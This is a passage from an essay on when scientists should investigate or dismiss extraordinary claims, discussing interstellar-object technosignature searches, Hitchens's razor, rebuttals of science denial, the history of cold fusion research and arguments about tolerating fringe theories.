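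After a result like this, another search is worth doing only if it could find something the first would have missed. Li, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST*, used a larger telescope in China on four dates and could have detected a transmitter of about three thousandths of a watt. They found no credible signal. Both teams looked for narrowband signals, which occupy a tiny range of frequencies. *Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes a search of the same telescope's data for signals that repeat at intervals, because a transmitter might not transmit continuously.

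The rule has two gaps. First, it leaves out what scientists learn when the answer is no. Fischer describes "no-lose" experiments, in which scientists would learn a great deal from either answer. Before physicists found the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, they broadly agreed that ruling it out would also advance their field. Second, the rule applies to each test separately, although money spent on one test is not available for another. A search can have an expected benefit above its cost and still be a worse use of the money than another search.

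Anyone who weighs the cost of testing a claim against its possible payoff has to guess most of the numbers. Peirce imagined a man who claimed that he could turn lead into gold, and said he would answer, "I haven't time to make gold." A cheap method might be worth $10 billion, which would justify a $100 test if the chance of success were better than one in a hundred million. The man can always reply that his method is worth a thousand times more. People should ask how he estimated the value of the prize as well as the chance of success. A large prize can still justify research into an improbable idea, as the philosopher Huw Price has argued about cold fusion.

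### The sceptic's dilemma

Believers often ask a sceptic to explain one particular case. Pigliucci and Boudry think this puts her in a difficult position. If she refuses, she seems to have no answer. If she finds a natural explanation for one UFO sighting, she seems to accept a duty to explain every other sighting believers bring her, and she is bound to fail eventually. They say that even committed sceptics admit they cannot identify a small share of the reported UFOs they investigate, at most 10 per cent and probably much less.

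By contrast, American intelligence agencies could explain only one of the 144 intriguing incidents they reviewed, according to Scientific American's *Harvard’s Avi Loeb Thinks We Should Study UFOs—and He’s Not Wrong*. The two figures do not conflict, because the agencies were not reviewing a typical sample of reported sightings. We can learn little from an unexplained share unless we know how investigators chose the cases and how much information they had about each.

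Pigliucci and Boudry offer the sceptic three replies. First, investigators have limited resources, so they will sometimes be unable to identify what a witness saw. Second, even in established science the evidence may be missing or out of reach, as with the origin of life, which biologists still cannot explain. Third, as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn observed, successful sciences always have unsolved puzzles. Scientists have reason to look for a new framework only when the puzzles become numerous and widespread.

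The first two replies explain why some cases would remain unsolved even if no alien had ever visited. If witnesses often give a vague description and no photograph, investigators will fail to identify many ordinary aircraft, so the unsolved cases are weak evidence for aliens. This explanation would be unconvincing if the best-documented cases were the hardest to explain, so sceptics should check whether the unexplained share of cases falls as the records improve.

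Kuhn's point is harder to apply, because he did not say how many puzzles are too many. Pigliucci and Boudry say that the puzzles creationists raise about evolution fall far short of that. They also argue that when a creationist says an organ could not have evolved, biologists need only describe a plausible way it could have, without showing that it actually evolved that way. This is fair, because a possible route is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. Biologists would need more evidence to claim that the organ did evolve that way.

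The sceptic can also avoid the dilemma by agreeing on terms in advance. Before she studies a photograph, she can ask the ufologist how much confidence he will lose if it turns out to show a balloon. If he says none, the photograph was not one of his reasons for believing, and she need not spend time on it. She could also offer to investigate ten reports chosen at random, since both of them would learn more from those than from ten that he picked.

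### Hitchens's razor

People who do not want to investigate a claim at all often quote the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who wrote in *God Is Not Great* (2007) that "what can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence". This principle, now called Hitchens's razor, resembles an older Latin saying that people may freely deny whatever others freely assert.

The razor works best on claims with low prior probabilities. If the hiker says that he saw a bear, his friend will probably believe him without a photograph, since people often see bears and he has no reason to lie. His word is some evidence, which is enough for an ordinary claim. If he says that invisible apes live on the moon, he has no way of knowing this, and she can dismiss it at once. Everything people know about apes and the moon is already evidence against the claim, so she does not have to collect more.

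As worded, Hitchens's razor applies only to claims made without evidence. The hiker has a blurred photograph and a plaster cast. His friend may think a bear could easily have produced both, or that they are too weak to overcome a low prior, or she may have no time to examine them. Any of these may be a good reason to remain unconvinced, but she cannot honestly say he has offered nothing. If she also applies the razor to claims with weak evidence, she can dismiss almost any new idea, since the first evidence for one is usually weak.

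### Refusing to look

The hiker could object that people who refuse to look for evidence cannot complain that there isn't any. He is right, because evidence could exist that nobody has found for lack of looking.

Someone who doubts that Bigfoot exists can rely on its low prior probability and on other people's searches, as long as she keeps the two reasons separate. Bigfoot would be very surprising given what we know about apes, which is a good reason for doubt even if nobody has looked for one, but the fact that nobody has ever found one is a good reason only if somebody has looked.

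### Loeb's funding objection

The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb makes a more practical version of the complaint. He has argued that 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that passed through the solar system in 2017, may have been alien technology. In The Hill's *UFOs* (2023), he says that scientists who demand extraordinary evidence without looking for it are making a self-fulfilling prophecy. He argues that extraordinary evidence requires extraordinary funding, and points out that physicists needed the $10 billion Large Hadron Collider to test supersymmetry, a theory that predicts a set of undiscovered particles. In a conversation with the Marginalia Review of Books (2022), he says the collider did not find those particles where theorists had expected them.

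Eldadi and colleagues, who include Loeb, apply this objection to 3I/ATLAS. They complain that no space agency had funded a mission to intercept an interstellar object, although astronomers expect to find many more. NASA's programme to search for extraterrestrial intelligence ended in 1993, after a senator mocked it as a hunt for Martians, and the field has received very little federal money since. Eldadi and colleagues argue that the research lacks funding because it lacks credibility, and that the shortage of funding in turn keeps its credibility low.

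One reply to Loeb is that he wants to skip a requirement everyone else has to meet. The University of Auckland's *Harvard professor alien claims a disservice to science* (2021) compares him to a shopper who complains that the cashier wants money. This is a good reply if he is asking other scientists to believe him, but not if he is asking for funding to investigate, because nobody can produce the evidence before doing the research.

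Anyone can use Loeb's slogan to ask for money. A ghost hunter could also say that he will find extraordinary evidence once somebody pays for it. Loeb himself remarked in the interview that "the world of ideas is infinite", but budgets are limited. His comparison with the collider also leaves out much of the reason for building it, which was that it would teach physicists something important about the Higgs boson whether or not supersymmetry was true. A mission to a strange comet might have a similar advantage, since planetary scientists would value close-up pictures of a natural object from another star. That is a better argument for the mission than the small chance of finding a machine.

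Loeb has made a better argument elsewhere. In *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial*, Lingam and Loeb (2018) estimate how likely a search for intelligent life is to succeed compared with a search for microbes. They conclude that the search for intelligent life may deserve at least $10 million a year, given what the United States already spends on the search for microbes, if technological species last more than a thousand years on average. Nobody knows how long such species last, but a critic can see the assumption and argue about it.

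Eldadi and colleagues also try to reverse the burden of proof. They estimate that the observable universe has 10²² habitable planets, and argue that the extraordinary claim is that only ours has a technological civilisation. They also cite a survey in which 58.2 per cent of astrobiologists thought intelligent life exists elsewhere. If they are right, this is a reason to search for other civilisations, but it is much weaker evidence that one of them sent a particular object past the sun. In *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) concede that a natural origin is by far the most likely.

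Loeb and his critics may disagree less than their public arguments suggest. Szocik and Loeb (2026), in *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, argue that an unusual object can justify more observations without justifying the belief that it is artificial. They use a scale on which Loeb and others placed the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS at level 4, a candidate for alien technology. They stress that the level is not a probability. They also accept that costly missions need more than a high score, and that special attention should stop once natural explanations are adequate. Observations have since established that 3I/ATLAS behaves like a comet.

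The remaining disagreement is largely about cost. Astronomers examined the object with several radio telescopes, but a spacecraft to intercept it would be far more expensive. If the mission cost $1 billion and were certain to recognise an alien probe, and finding one were worth $100 billion, the mission would be justified only if the chance of a probe were above one in a hundred. This leaves aside what the mission would teach us about comets. Money could also come from private donors. According to Smithsonian Magazine, donors offered Loeb $1.7 million for his Galileo Project, which monitors the sky for unusual objects.

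### Answering false claims in public

Scientists who ignore a false claim may also leave other people to believe it. The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch studied this risk in six online experiments, published in 2019, with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. Participants heard or read a discussion in which somebody denied established science, about vaccination in five experiments and climate change in one. In some versions, nobody answered the denier. In others, an advocate of science gave the facts ("topic rebuttal"), exposed the misleading technique ("technique rebuttal"), or did both. For example, when one denier demanded that a vaccine be completely safe, the advocate pointed out that no medical product can be.

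Schmid and Betsch measured participants' attitudes, and their intentions to get vaccinated or act on climate change, before and after the discussion. The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. When an advocate took part, attitudes were 0.49 standard deviations better and intentions were 0.57 better. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Kind of rebuttal | Benefit to attitudes | Benefit to intentions |
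|---|---|---|
| Giving the facts | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Exposing the technique | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Doing both was no more effective than doing one. Schmid and Betsch also found no sign that rebuttals backfired by strengthening false beliefs, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. Brewminate's *Talking to science deniers is not entirely hopeless* reports that the researchers whose work popularised the backfire effect no longer endorse the popular version of it.

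These results do not give scientists a duty to debate everyone. In most of the experiments, the discussion left the audience worse off even when an advocate took part. Schmid and Betsch therefore say that a scientist should refuse to take part if her refusal would cause the organisers to cancel the event. They also measured only immediate effects, and people do not always act on their intentions.

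The experiments are most relevant when a false claim already has an audience and could hurt people. A doctor has a stronger reason to answer a rumour about vaccines than a zoologist has to answer one about Bigfoot, because a mistake about vaccines could do more harm. Answering a claim also takes much less work than testing it. The doctor can cite existing safety studies, or explain why it is unreasonable to demand perfect safety, without running a new trial.

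### Dismissing an argument without finding its flaw

Sometimes a sceptic does listen to an argument and cannot find anything wrong with it. Suppose the hiker's friend meets a believer in telepathy who gives her a long statistical argument. She follows every step, and each seems right. It may seem dishonest for her to keep disbelieving the conclusion.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that a person can know an argument is misleading even if she finds each step convincing and cannot say which one is wrong. For example, the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a tortoise that has a head start. Few people can explain what is wrong with his argument, but everyone knows that the runner will pass the tortoise. Fantl thinks that a person who knows an argument is misleading often should not engage with it open-mindedly,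 which would mean being ready to change her mind if she failed to find the mistake.

The less a person knows about a subject, the less weight she should give to her own failure to find a flaw in an argument about it. As with any search that finds nothing, the weight depends on how likely she was to miss a flaw that was there. A beginner in statistics who would miss a real flaw nine times in ten should multiply her odds that the argument is sound by only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, when she finds none. A statistician who would miss it one time in ten should multiply the odds by ten.

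The friend can reject an argument whose flaw she cannot find only if she has an independent reason to think the conclusion false. Without that condition, ignorant people could ignore everything, including good arguments that they are wrong. She has such a reason in the case of telepathy, because many careful experiments have failed to find psychic powers. She has none if the argument is all she knows about the question. She should also take the argument more seriously if capable statisticians study it for years and cannot find a flaw either. She can say that she thinks the argument contains a mistake she cannot find, but not that she has refuted it.

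### One scientist and science as a whole

No individual astronomer has a duty to examine UFO photographs. But if every astronomer declines for that reason, a real discovery could go unnoticed. Scientists can have a collective duty to examine such claims even though no single scientist would do wrong by leaving the work to others.

Scientists can meet this duty without spending much. If a thousand researchers work on the most promising hypothesis, the last ten probably add little. Those ten might learn more by testing ideas that nobody else is testing, even if most of the ideas are wrong. Duerr and Fischer note that scientists can pursue several rival theories at once, because pursuing a theory does not commit anyone to believing it. This supports reserving some money for unlikely ideas, but it does not show that any particular one should be funded.

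Applicants with unpopular ideas should also get a fair hearing. Szocik and Loeb recommend that funders judge a proposal by the quality of its data, its testable predictions and its expected scientific value, rather than by the reputation of the idea. Open data also help. Jacobson-Bell and colleagues say anyone can download their observations of 3I/ATLAS, so a reader who distrusts their conclusion can check the nine signals.

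An individual scientist's duties are lighter, though she should not stop others from testing a claim with their own time and money. If the hiker brings a zoologist a bone, she may tell him she is too busy to examine it, but she can also refer him to a museum that might.

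## Cold fusion, a claim that was tested, dropped and partly reopened

Scientists leave most fringe hypotheses untested, but in 1989 laboratories around the world hurried to test cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei could fuse in a jar near room temperature. Most found nothing, and within about a year most physicists had stopped looking. Whether they stopped too soon is still an open question.

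### The cell in Utah

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a history of the episode, quotes the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who wrote that the two men feared Steven Jones, a rival at a nearby university, would beat them to it. The short paper Fleischmann and Pons published in April left out much of what other laboratories needed to know.

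Physics Today (1989) describes their apparatus as a glass jar of heavy water in which a grid of platinum wires surrounded a thin piece of palladium. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. When an electric current splits the heavy water, oxygen bubbles off at the platinum and some of the deuterium enters the palladium, which can absorb hundreds of times its own volume of the gas. Fleischmann and Pons reported that a cell supplied with one watt of electricity gave off four watts of heat. They thought this was more heat than any chemical reaction could produce and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

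### Why physicists doubted it

Atomic nuclei carry a positive charge, so they repel each other. They fuse only if they come close enough for the very short-range nuclear force to pull them together. Extreme heat in the sun makes nuclei move fast enough for this to happen, but deuterium in a jar moves far too slowly. Packing it into palladium doesn't obviously help, because the deuterium atoms there sit farther apart than the two atoms in a molecule of deuterium gas, which does not noticeably fuse. Deming leaves this knowledge out when he counts cold fusion as an ordinary claim.

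The other reason for doubt was the lack of radiation. Two deuterium nuclei can fuse in three ways. ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), a presentation from a US energy research agency, gives the energy each releases in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

| Products | Energy released | Share of ordinary reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 MeV | about half |
| Tritium and a proton | 4.03 MeV | about half |
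| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | 23.9 MeV | fewer than one in a million |

The two common reactions release 3.65 MeV on average. One MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so this is about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule per second, and producing one watt therefore takes

1 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second.

Half of these reactions release a neutron, or about 850 billion neutrons per second per watt. The three extra watts that Fleischmann and Pons reported would have meant about 2.6 trillion per second. Anyone working beside the unshielded jar would have received a fatal dose within hours, yet physicists noted that Pons's graduate student was in good health. Even a crude detector would have registered the neutrons.

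Fleischmann and Pons accepted that ordinary fusion could explain only a small part of the heat, and suggested that an unknown nuclear process produced the rest. This version is harder to refute because it does not predict large numbers of neutrons, but it is also less probable to begin with. The process would have to overcome the repulsion between nuclei, avoid the two usual outcomes, and release its energy as heat without dangerous radiation. The nuclear chemist John Huizenga, who helped lead a government review of the claim, described these as three separate miracles. The rare reaction that makes helium-4 does not meet the third requirement, since one watt from it would come with about 260 billion gamma rays a second.

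Still, cold fusion is not as improbable as a perpetual-motion machine. The philosopher Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, points out that the energy certainly exists inside the nuclei. Every physicist he asked agreed that an unknown way of releasing it was very unlikely, but that no conclusive argument ruled it out.

### The tests of 1989

At Caltech, the chemist Nathan Lewis and the physicist Charles Barnes built their own cells and found no excess heat, neutrons or other products of fusion. On 1 May, less than six weeks after the press conference, Lewis told a meeting of physicists in Baltimore how the Utah chemists could have misled themselves. Some parts of the liquid might have been hotter than others, so a thermometer in one place would have given the wrong figure for the total heat. The cell might have stored energy chemically and released it later. Fleischmann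 and Pons had also run too few control experiments, such as running the same cell with ordinary water.

Scientists at MIT tested the claim as well. They also examined a graph that Fleischmann and Pons had offered as evidence of gamma rays, and showed that real gamma rays would have produced a peak of a different shape in the detector. Even Messinger and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, call the graph a blunder.

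Harwell, a British atomic research laboratory, had better access than most because Fleischmann was a consultant there and advised the team. The Harwell scientists measured heat with three designs of calorimeter and looked for neutrons and gamma rays. That November, they reported in Nature that they had found no evidence of fusion. A group led by the physicist Michael Salamon put radiation detectors beside Fleischmann and Pons's own cells in Utah. They also found no sign of fusion, and errors in copying the apparatus could not explain that result.

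These searches for radiation are strong evidence against ordinary fusion. The searches for heat are weaker evidence against an unknown process, because Fleischmann and Pons said only 10 to 20 per cent of their palladium electrodes produced excess heat. According to Messinger and colleagues, MIT tested just one. Even if the claim were true, a single electrode would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of producing no excess heat, so MIT's result should barely have changed anyone's mind. Twenty failures would divide the odds on the claim by about 8 if one electrode in ten works, and by about 87 if one in five does.

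This assumes that the electrodes fail independently. If none of them absorbed enough deuterium, we learn little more from testing twenty than from testing one. Goodstein reported in 1994 that American and Japanese groups saw excess heat only when the palladium held at least 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. Too little deuterium is a better excuse for missing evidence than Bigfoot burying its dead, because a laboratory can measure the ratio separately from the heat. Some early testers did at least give the metal time to absorb deuterium. Ames Laboratory's *Report to Energy Research Advisory Board on Cold Fusion Research* (1989) describes one run of about two weeks and another of about four.

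Messinger and colleagues argue that most of the 1989 tests were not replications, because nobody outside Utah had full instructions. They quote the electrochemist Michael McKubre, a leading figure in the field, who knew of only one group that had tried to copy the original experiment exactly. That group reported success in 1996, with excess heat of up to 5 per cent below 70°C, about 10 per cent between 70°C and 99°C, and as much as 150 per cent at boiling point. Heat is hardest to measure at boiling point, because steam can carry droplets out of the cell and make it seem that more water has boiled away than really has.

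A failed test of a different set-up is weak evidence against the original. But Fleischmann and Pons had announced a discovery without explaining how to repeat it, and giving those instructions was part of their burden of proof. Other scientists could fairly say that the two men had not proved their claim, but they needed more than a few weeks of improvised heat measurements to say that no such effect existed.

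### Two government reviews

In April 1989 the US energy secretary asked an advisory panel to assess cold fusion. The panel visited laboratories and held five public meetings. By July its draft report called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. The panel advised against special funding or new research centres in its final report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989). It supported modest funding for careful experiments through the usual channels, and wanted those experiments to focus on confirming or disproving the excess heat.

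Norman Ramsey, a physicist who had just won a Nobel Prize and led the panel with Huizenga, threatened to resign unless his colleagues added a preamble. In it, the panel acknowledged that even one short but genuine episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary. It also noted that supporters could dismiss any negative result by saying the cell had failed for unknown reasons, so it would not say categorically that every claim had been proved or disproved.

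Messinger and colleagues think so much was at stake that the panel should have looked for convincing evidence that cold fusion was not real, rather than convincing evidence that it was. They compare the panel's approach to a court that treats a lack of proof of innocence as proof of guilt. The comparison is unfair because the panel declined to create a special programme but left researchers free to apply for ordinary grants. The panel's critics have a better complaint if those applications never had a real chance.

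The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) came from a second review, requested by a group of scientists in the field. Eighteen reviewers read a survey of the evidence by McKubre and other supporters. About a third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place. Nearly all the reviewers thought funding agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals, though some researchers complain that money remained as hard to get as before. Messinger and colleagues take the review as a sign that cold fusion did not deserve its reputation as pseudoscience. That seems right, but most of the reviewers were unconvinced by the supporters' account of fifteen years of further work.

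### Google and the programmes that followed

Google began paying for a new investigation in 2015, and eventually funded about 30 researchers on some 12 projects. *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research*, a sceptical account, puts the cost at about $10 million. The researchers, led by the chemist Curtis Berlinguette, reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Nature, 2019) that they had found no evidence of the effect. They thought continued scepticism was justified, but that the dismissal in 1989 might have been premature, because nobody had yet credibly created and studied the conditions that supporters considered necessary.

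One difficulty was keeping enough deuterium in the palladium. Berlinguette said in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* that the heavily loaded metal does not stay stable long enough for reliable measurements. The Google programme is therefore good evidence against the versions of cold fusion it tested, but weaker evidence against the version that needs very high loading. This difficulty also casts some doubt on the earlier successes. If a well-funded team could not keep palladium in this state, the groups that reported doing so in the 1990s either had a skill they never passed on or measured something wrongly.

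Google's involvement made the subject more respectable, and public money followed. The European Union gave nearly €4 million to the HERMES project and €5.7 million to CleanHME, both for 2020 to 2024. In the United States, ARPA-E put about $10 million into eight projects. The agency wanted either an experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat on demand or good grounds for ruling the effect out. It also asked researchers to concentrate on neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles, because an error in measuring heat can look like a discovery and nuclear products are much harder to attribute to error.

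CleanHME scientists reported in 2025 that they had seen signs of a new way for deuterium nuclei to react at very low energies. These nuclei came from an accelerator and still had far more energy than any in a jar at room temperature. Messinger and colleagues describe early reports from the ARPA-E programme as encouraging, but in January 2026 they still wrote of an indisputable, repeatable experiment as something the programme might achieve.

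### The experiment of 2025

*Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* (Chen, Maiwald and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known recent result, from Berlinguette's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The team fired a beam of deuterium ions at a piece of palladium, and some of the ions fused with deuterium already in the metal. The team then used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium into the palladium. UBC Chemistry says one volt had the same effect as 800 atmospheres of pressure. The fusion rate rose by an average of 15 per cent, give or take about 2.

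Fleischmann and Pons claimed that electrochemistry could cause fusion by itself. In the 2025 experiment, an accelerator causes the fusion by giving the ions enough energy to overcome their repulsion. The electrochemistry only gives the ions more deuterium to hit. The device also uses far more energy than it releases, with an output of about a billionth of a watt for an input of 15 watts, according to Nature Asia.

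This tiny output makes the missing neutrons of 1989 even harder to explain. Chen and colleagues counted neutrons instead of measuring heat, and they could measure a 15 per cent change in the rate even though a billionth of a watt of ordinary fusion releases only about 850 neutrons a second. If ordinary fusion had produced the heat that Fleischmann and Pons reported, it would have released about three billion times as many.

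The science writer Philip Ball says in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the result vindicates the view of Berlinguette's team that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion turned out not to exist. Other researchers are exploring similar methods. Berkeley Lab (2026) is offering licences for a technique in which alpha particles from a radioactive source set off fusion in metal loaded with deuterium. There too, the initial energy comes from outside the metal, and the reactions release the usual neutrons and protons.

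### Price's argument for looking again

Price thinks that scientists were wrong to abandon cold fusion, whether or not it is real. His argument runs as follows.

1. Cold fusion has such a bad reputation that scientists endanger their own by taking it seriously. Price calls this a "reputation trap".
2. The trap keeps away the people who could check new evidence, so the bad reputation can last even if it is undeserved.
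3. Wrongly dismissing cold fusion could cost the world a cheap and clean source of energy, while wrongly pursuing it would waste only some time and money.
4. When a false negative would cost so much more than a false positive, even a small probability is enough to justify serious study.
5. The evidence gives cold fusion at least that small probability.
6. Scientists should therefore study it, and should stop punishing colleagues who do.

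There is good evidence that the trap exists. In 1990 an editor at Nature, David Lindley, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. Goodstein watched an Italian friend present new results to physicists in Rome in 1993, and wrote that they listened politely without hearing what he said. A US Navy scientist, Carl Gotzmer, has said people regarded work on the subject as "a career ender".

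Price suggests 5 per cent as a generous threshold, since hardly anyone would ignore a one in twenty chance of carbon-free energy. New Scientist argued in a 2016 editorial that cold fusion should not get public funding because there was still no compelling reason to think it would work. Price replied that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since a ship's captain should slow down unless he has compelling evidence that there are no icebergs.

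### Replies to Price

The biologist Jerry Coyne replied to an earlier version of Price's argument in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True. Coyne points out that scientists rushed to replicate the claim and failed. He also thinks they have a strong incentive to keep trying, because whoever confirmed cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. In his view, the repeated failures, the missing gamma rays and the field's "crankish atmosphere" are enough to explain its reputation.

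Coyne is right that scientists tested cold fusion before dismissing it. His point about the Nobel Prize is less convincing. Only someone who succeeded would win the prize, while anyone who looked and found nothing might lose a grant or a job. A young physicist who thought cold fusion had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real could very much want it tested and still leave the work to somebody else.

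Price says most of his critics accept that a large potential benefit can justify testing an unlikely idea. They deny that cold fusion is anywhere near likely enough. Someone who initially gave it one chance in a million would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 50,000 to reach Price's 5 per cent. Supporters have published hundreds of papers, but many of them rely on small differences in heat. If there is even one chance in a thousand that shared errors and selective reporting would produce such a literature without any fusion, the papers' combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000, however many there are. Price could answer that a million to one is too pessimistic for a process that breaks no basic law. The two sides would then be disagreeing about the prior probability, which they cannot settle by arguing over who bears the burden of proof.

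Price's demand for a compelling reason to think cold fusion will not work also goes too far. Taken literally, it would require funders to support any free-energy scheme that nobody had refuted. A captain who slows down loses a few hours, but money for cold fusion has to be taken from other work, perhaps on batteries or conventional fusion, which might also help to replace fossil fuels. The potential benefit also has to be multiplied by the chance that the next experiment would reveal it. By the early 1990s, another hurried repeat of the Utah experiment was unlikely to reveal anything new. A programme with better detectors, or one that could control how much deuterium the metal held, had a better chance. So physicists could reasonably stop repeating the 1989 experiments when they did, but they had no good reason to ridicule people who wanted to try something different.

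Messinger and colleagues go further. They are nearly certain that the critics of 1989 were reckless, and think the critics very probably threw away some interesting science. They also see a significant chance, hard to estimate, that the world lost an important technology. Price is one of the three, and the other two belong to a team that ARPA-E funds, so they want more research of the kind they do. They acknowledge this and call their history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased. They also say that error and ordinary chemistry probably cannot explain all the reported results, but they decline to argue the point, which is the one a sceptic would most want argued.

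### Andrea Rossi's reactor

When Price first published his argument in 2015, his main example was Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who had claimed since 2011 that a device called the E-Cat produced commercially useful heat. Price cited two favourable reports by Swedish and Italian physicists, a US patent, and a one-megawatt plant on trial in Florida. He thought fraud and large errors looked less and less likely, though he did not call the evidence conclusive.

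Coyne passed on a much less favourable account by the physicist Ethan Siegel. In one of the tests, Rossi helped to put in the fuel, start the reactor, shut it down and take out the powder that showed signs of a nuclear reaction. Siegel also argued that none of the testers was independent, since they had worked with Rossi or taken part in earlier tests. The same error or trick could therefore have affected more than one report, so a second report added much less evidence than it seemed to.

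The Florida trial ended in 2016, and the expert appointed to judge it reported that the plant had produced many times the energy it used. Rossi's American backer, Industrial Heat, did not believe this and refused to pay him an $89 million fee. Rossi sued, and the two sides settled in 2017. Price went to a demonstration in Stockholm later that year and was not convinced. In 2019 he conceded that Rossi's evidence was not strong enough to make the claim even 50 per cent likely, and that there were signs of dishonesty, especially in Rossi's dealings with Industrial Heat.

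Price's argument requires only a modest chance that something in the whole field is real, so Rossi's failure does not refute it. But the failure does suggest that Price judges such claims too generously. In 2022 he gave a probability of at least 80 per cent to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that says it has built devices that produce heat in this way. He reasoned that fraud was extremely unlikely and gross error fairly unlikely. He quoted a forecast from a Japanese business site of a prototype boiler in 2022 and a commercial one in 2023. In January 2026 Messinger and colleagues were still discussing what would happen if the company released a working reactor. New technology often arrives late, but someone who was 80 per cent confident in 2022 should be less confident now.

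### Warnings of catastrophe

Price had another reason to care about cold fusion. In 2012 he had helped to plan the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, and he noticed that some of its subjects also had a bad reputation. Warnings about new technologies often concern events that have never happened, so there is little data and a lot of speculation. People who give such warnings can seem like cranks, so colleagues may avoid them, but ignoring a true warning could be disastrous. Price therefore proposes the same rule for both cases, which he calls "high stakes/low bar": the worse a possible outcome, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He also wants scientists to stop using words like "crank" and "crackpot", which damage a person's standing without answering the argument.

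In both cases, if experts risk their reputations by examining an idea, their silence is weaker evidence against it, and we should ask how many have examined it. The idea may still be false, since mistaken ideas get bad reputations too.

The consequences of being wrong are less alike. If physicists were wrong to drop cold fusion, somebody can still discover it, and the world will have lost some decades of cheap energy. Nobody could correct a mistake that led to human extinction, so the case for examining a warning of extinction is stronger than the case for re-examining cold fusion. But a laboratory can test cold fusion safely for a few million dollars, whereas nobody can test a warning of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true. Acting on a false alarm could also do far more harm than a failed experiment if it meant giving up a useful technology, so anyone arguing for precaution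 about AI needs to address the drawbacks of each measure as well as the size of the danger.

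## Ideas that were dismissed and later accepted

Cold fusion is still unproved, but scientists have ridiculed other ideas that turned out to be true. Scholars once refused to believe that stones fall from the sky, most geologists denied that continents move, and most doctors doubted that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. People who believe in Bigfoot or alien visitors often cite such cases to argue that ridicule from experts is no reason to doubt their claims.

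### Gradowski's argument

The philosopher Laura Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, turns this complaint into a careful argument.

1. Scientists ridiculed or ignored several theories that are now part of mainstream science.
2. Science advanced when they finally accepted these theories.
3. Intolerance delayed the research, often by decades.
4. Intolerance of fringe theories therefore harms science, and scientists should be more wary of it.

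One of her little-known examples is the "milky sea", a stretch of glowing water that reaches the horizon. Sailors reported 235 of them between 1915 and 1993, and scientists often put the reports down to hallucination until researchers confirmed such sightings from old satellite images in 2005. Another is the idea that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. The biologist August Weismann called it absurd in the nineteenth century, and later experiments, such as giving a magnet to a carrier pigeon, seemed to support him. In 1966 two German researchers used electric coils to shift the magnetic field around some robins, and the birds changed the direction they tried to migrate.

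Gradowski answers the objection that tolerance would waste scarce time and money. She says that fringe researchers mostly pay for their own work, and that scientists could save the effort they now spend on discouraging these researchers. Her reply is convincing if tolerance only means letting others pursue a theory without interference, which is the minimum in her definition. But she also wants scientists to work out the most charitable version of each fringe theory, and that would take a lot of time.

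Another objection is that tolerance can kill people. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki's government took seriously the theory that a virus does not cause AIDS. Gradowski accepts that antiretroviral drugs might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives if the government had not done so. She answers that tolerating a theory is different from believing it, though she admits that tolerance can lead to belief. The distinction helps here, since a government can allow research into a theory without withholding drugs because of it.

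She also concedes that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, but thinks we can infer little from this because intolerance may have stopped them. That is a fair point about theories nobody has tested, but it does not explain the failure of Bem's precognition experiments, which his supporters helped to repeat.

### Stones from the sky

In the eighteenth century, scholars had understandable reasons to doubt people who said they had seen stones fall from the sky. Marvin (2007), in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*, explains that old stories also told of rains of blood, milk and wool. Many supposed "thunder-stones" had turned out to be fossils or prehistoric axe heads. Aristotle and Newton had taught that space beyond the Moon contained no small bodies, so falling stones had no obvious source.

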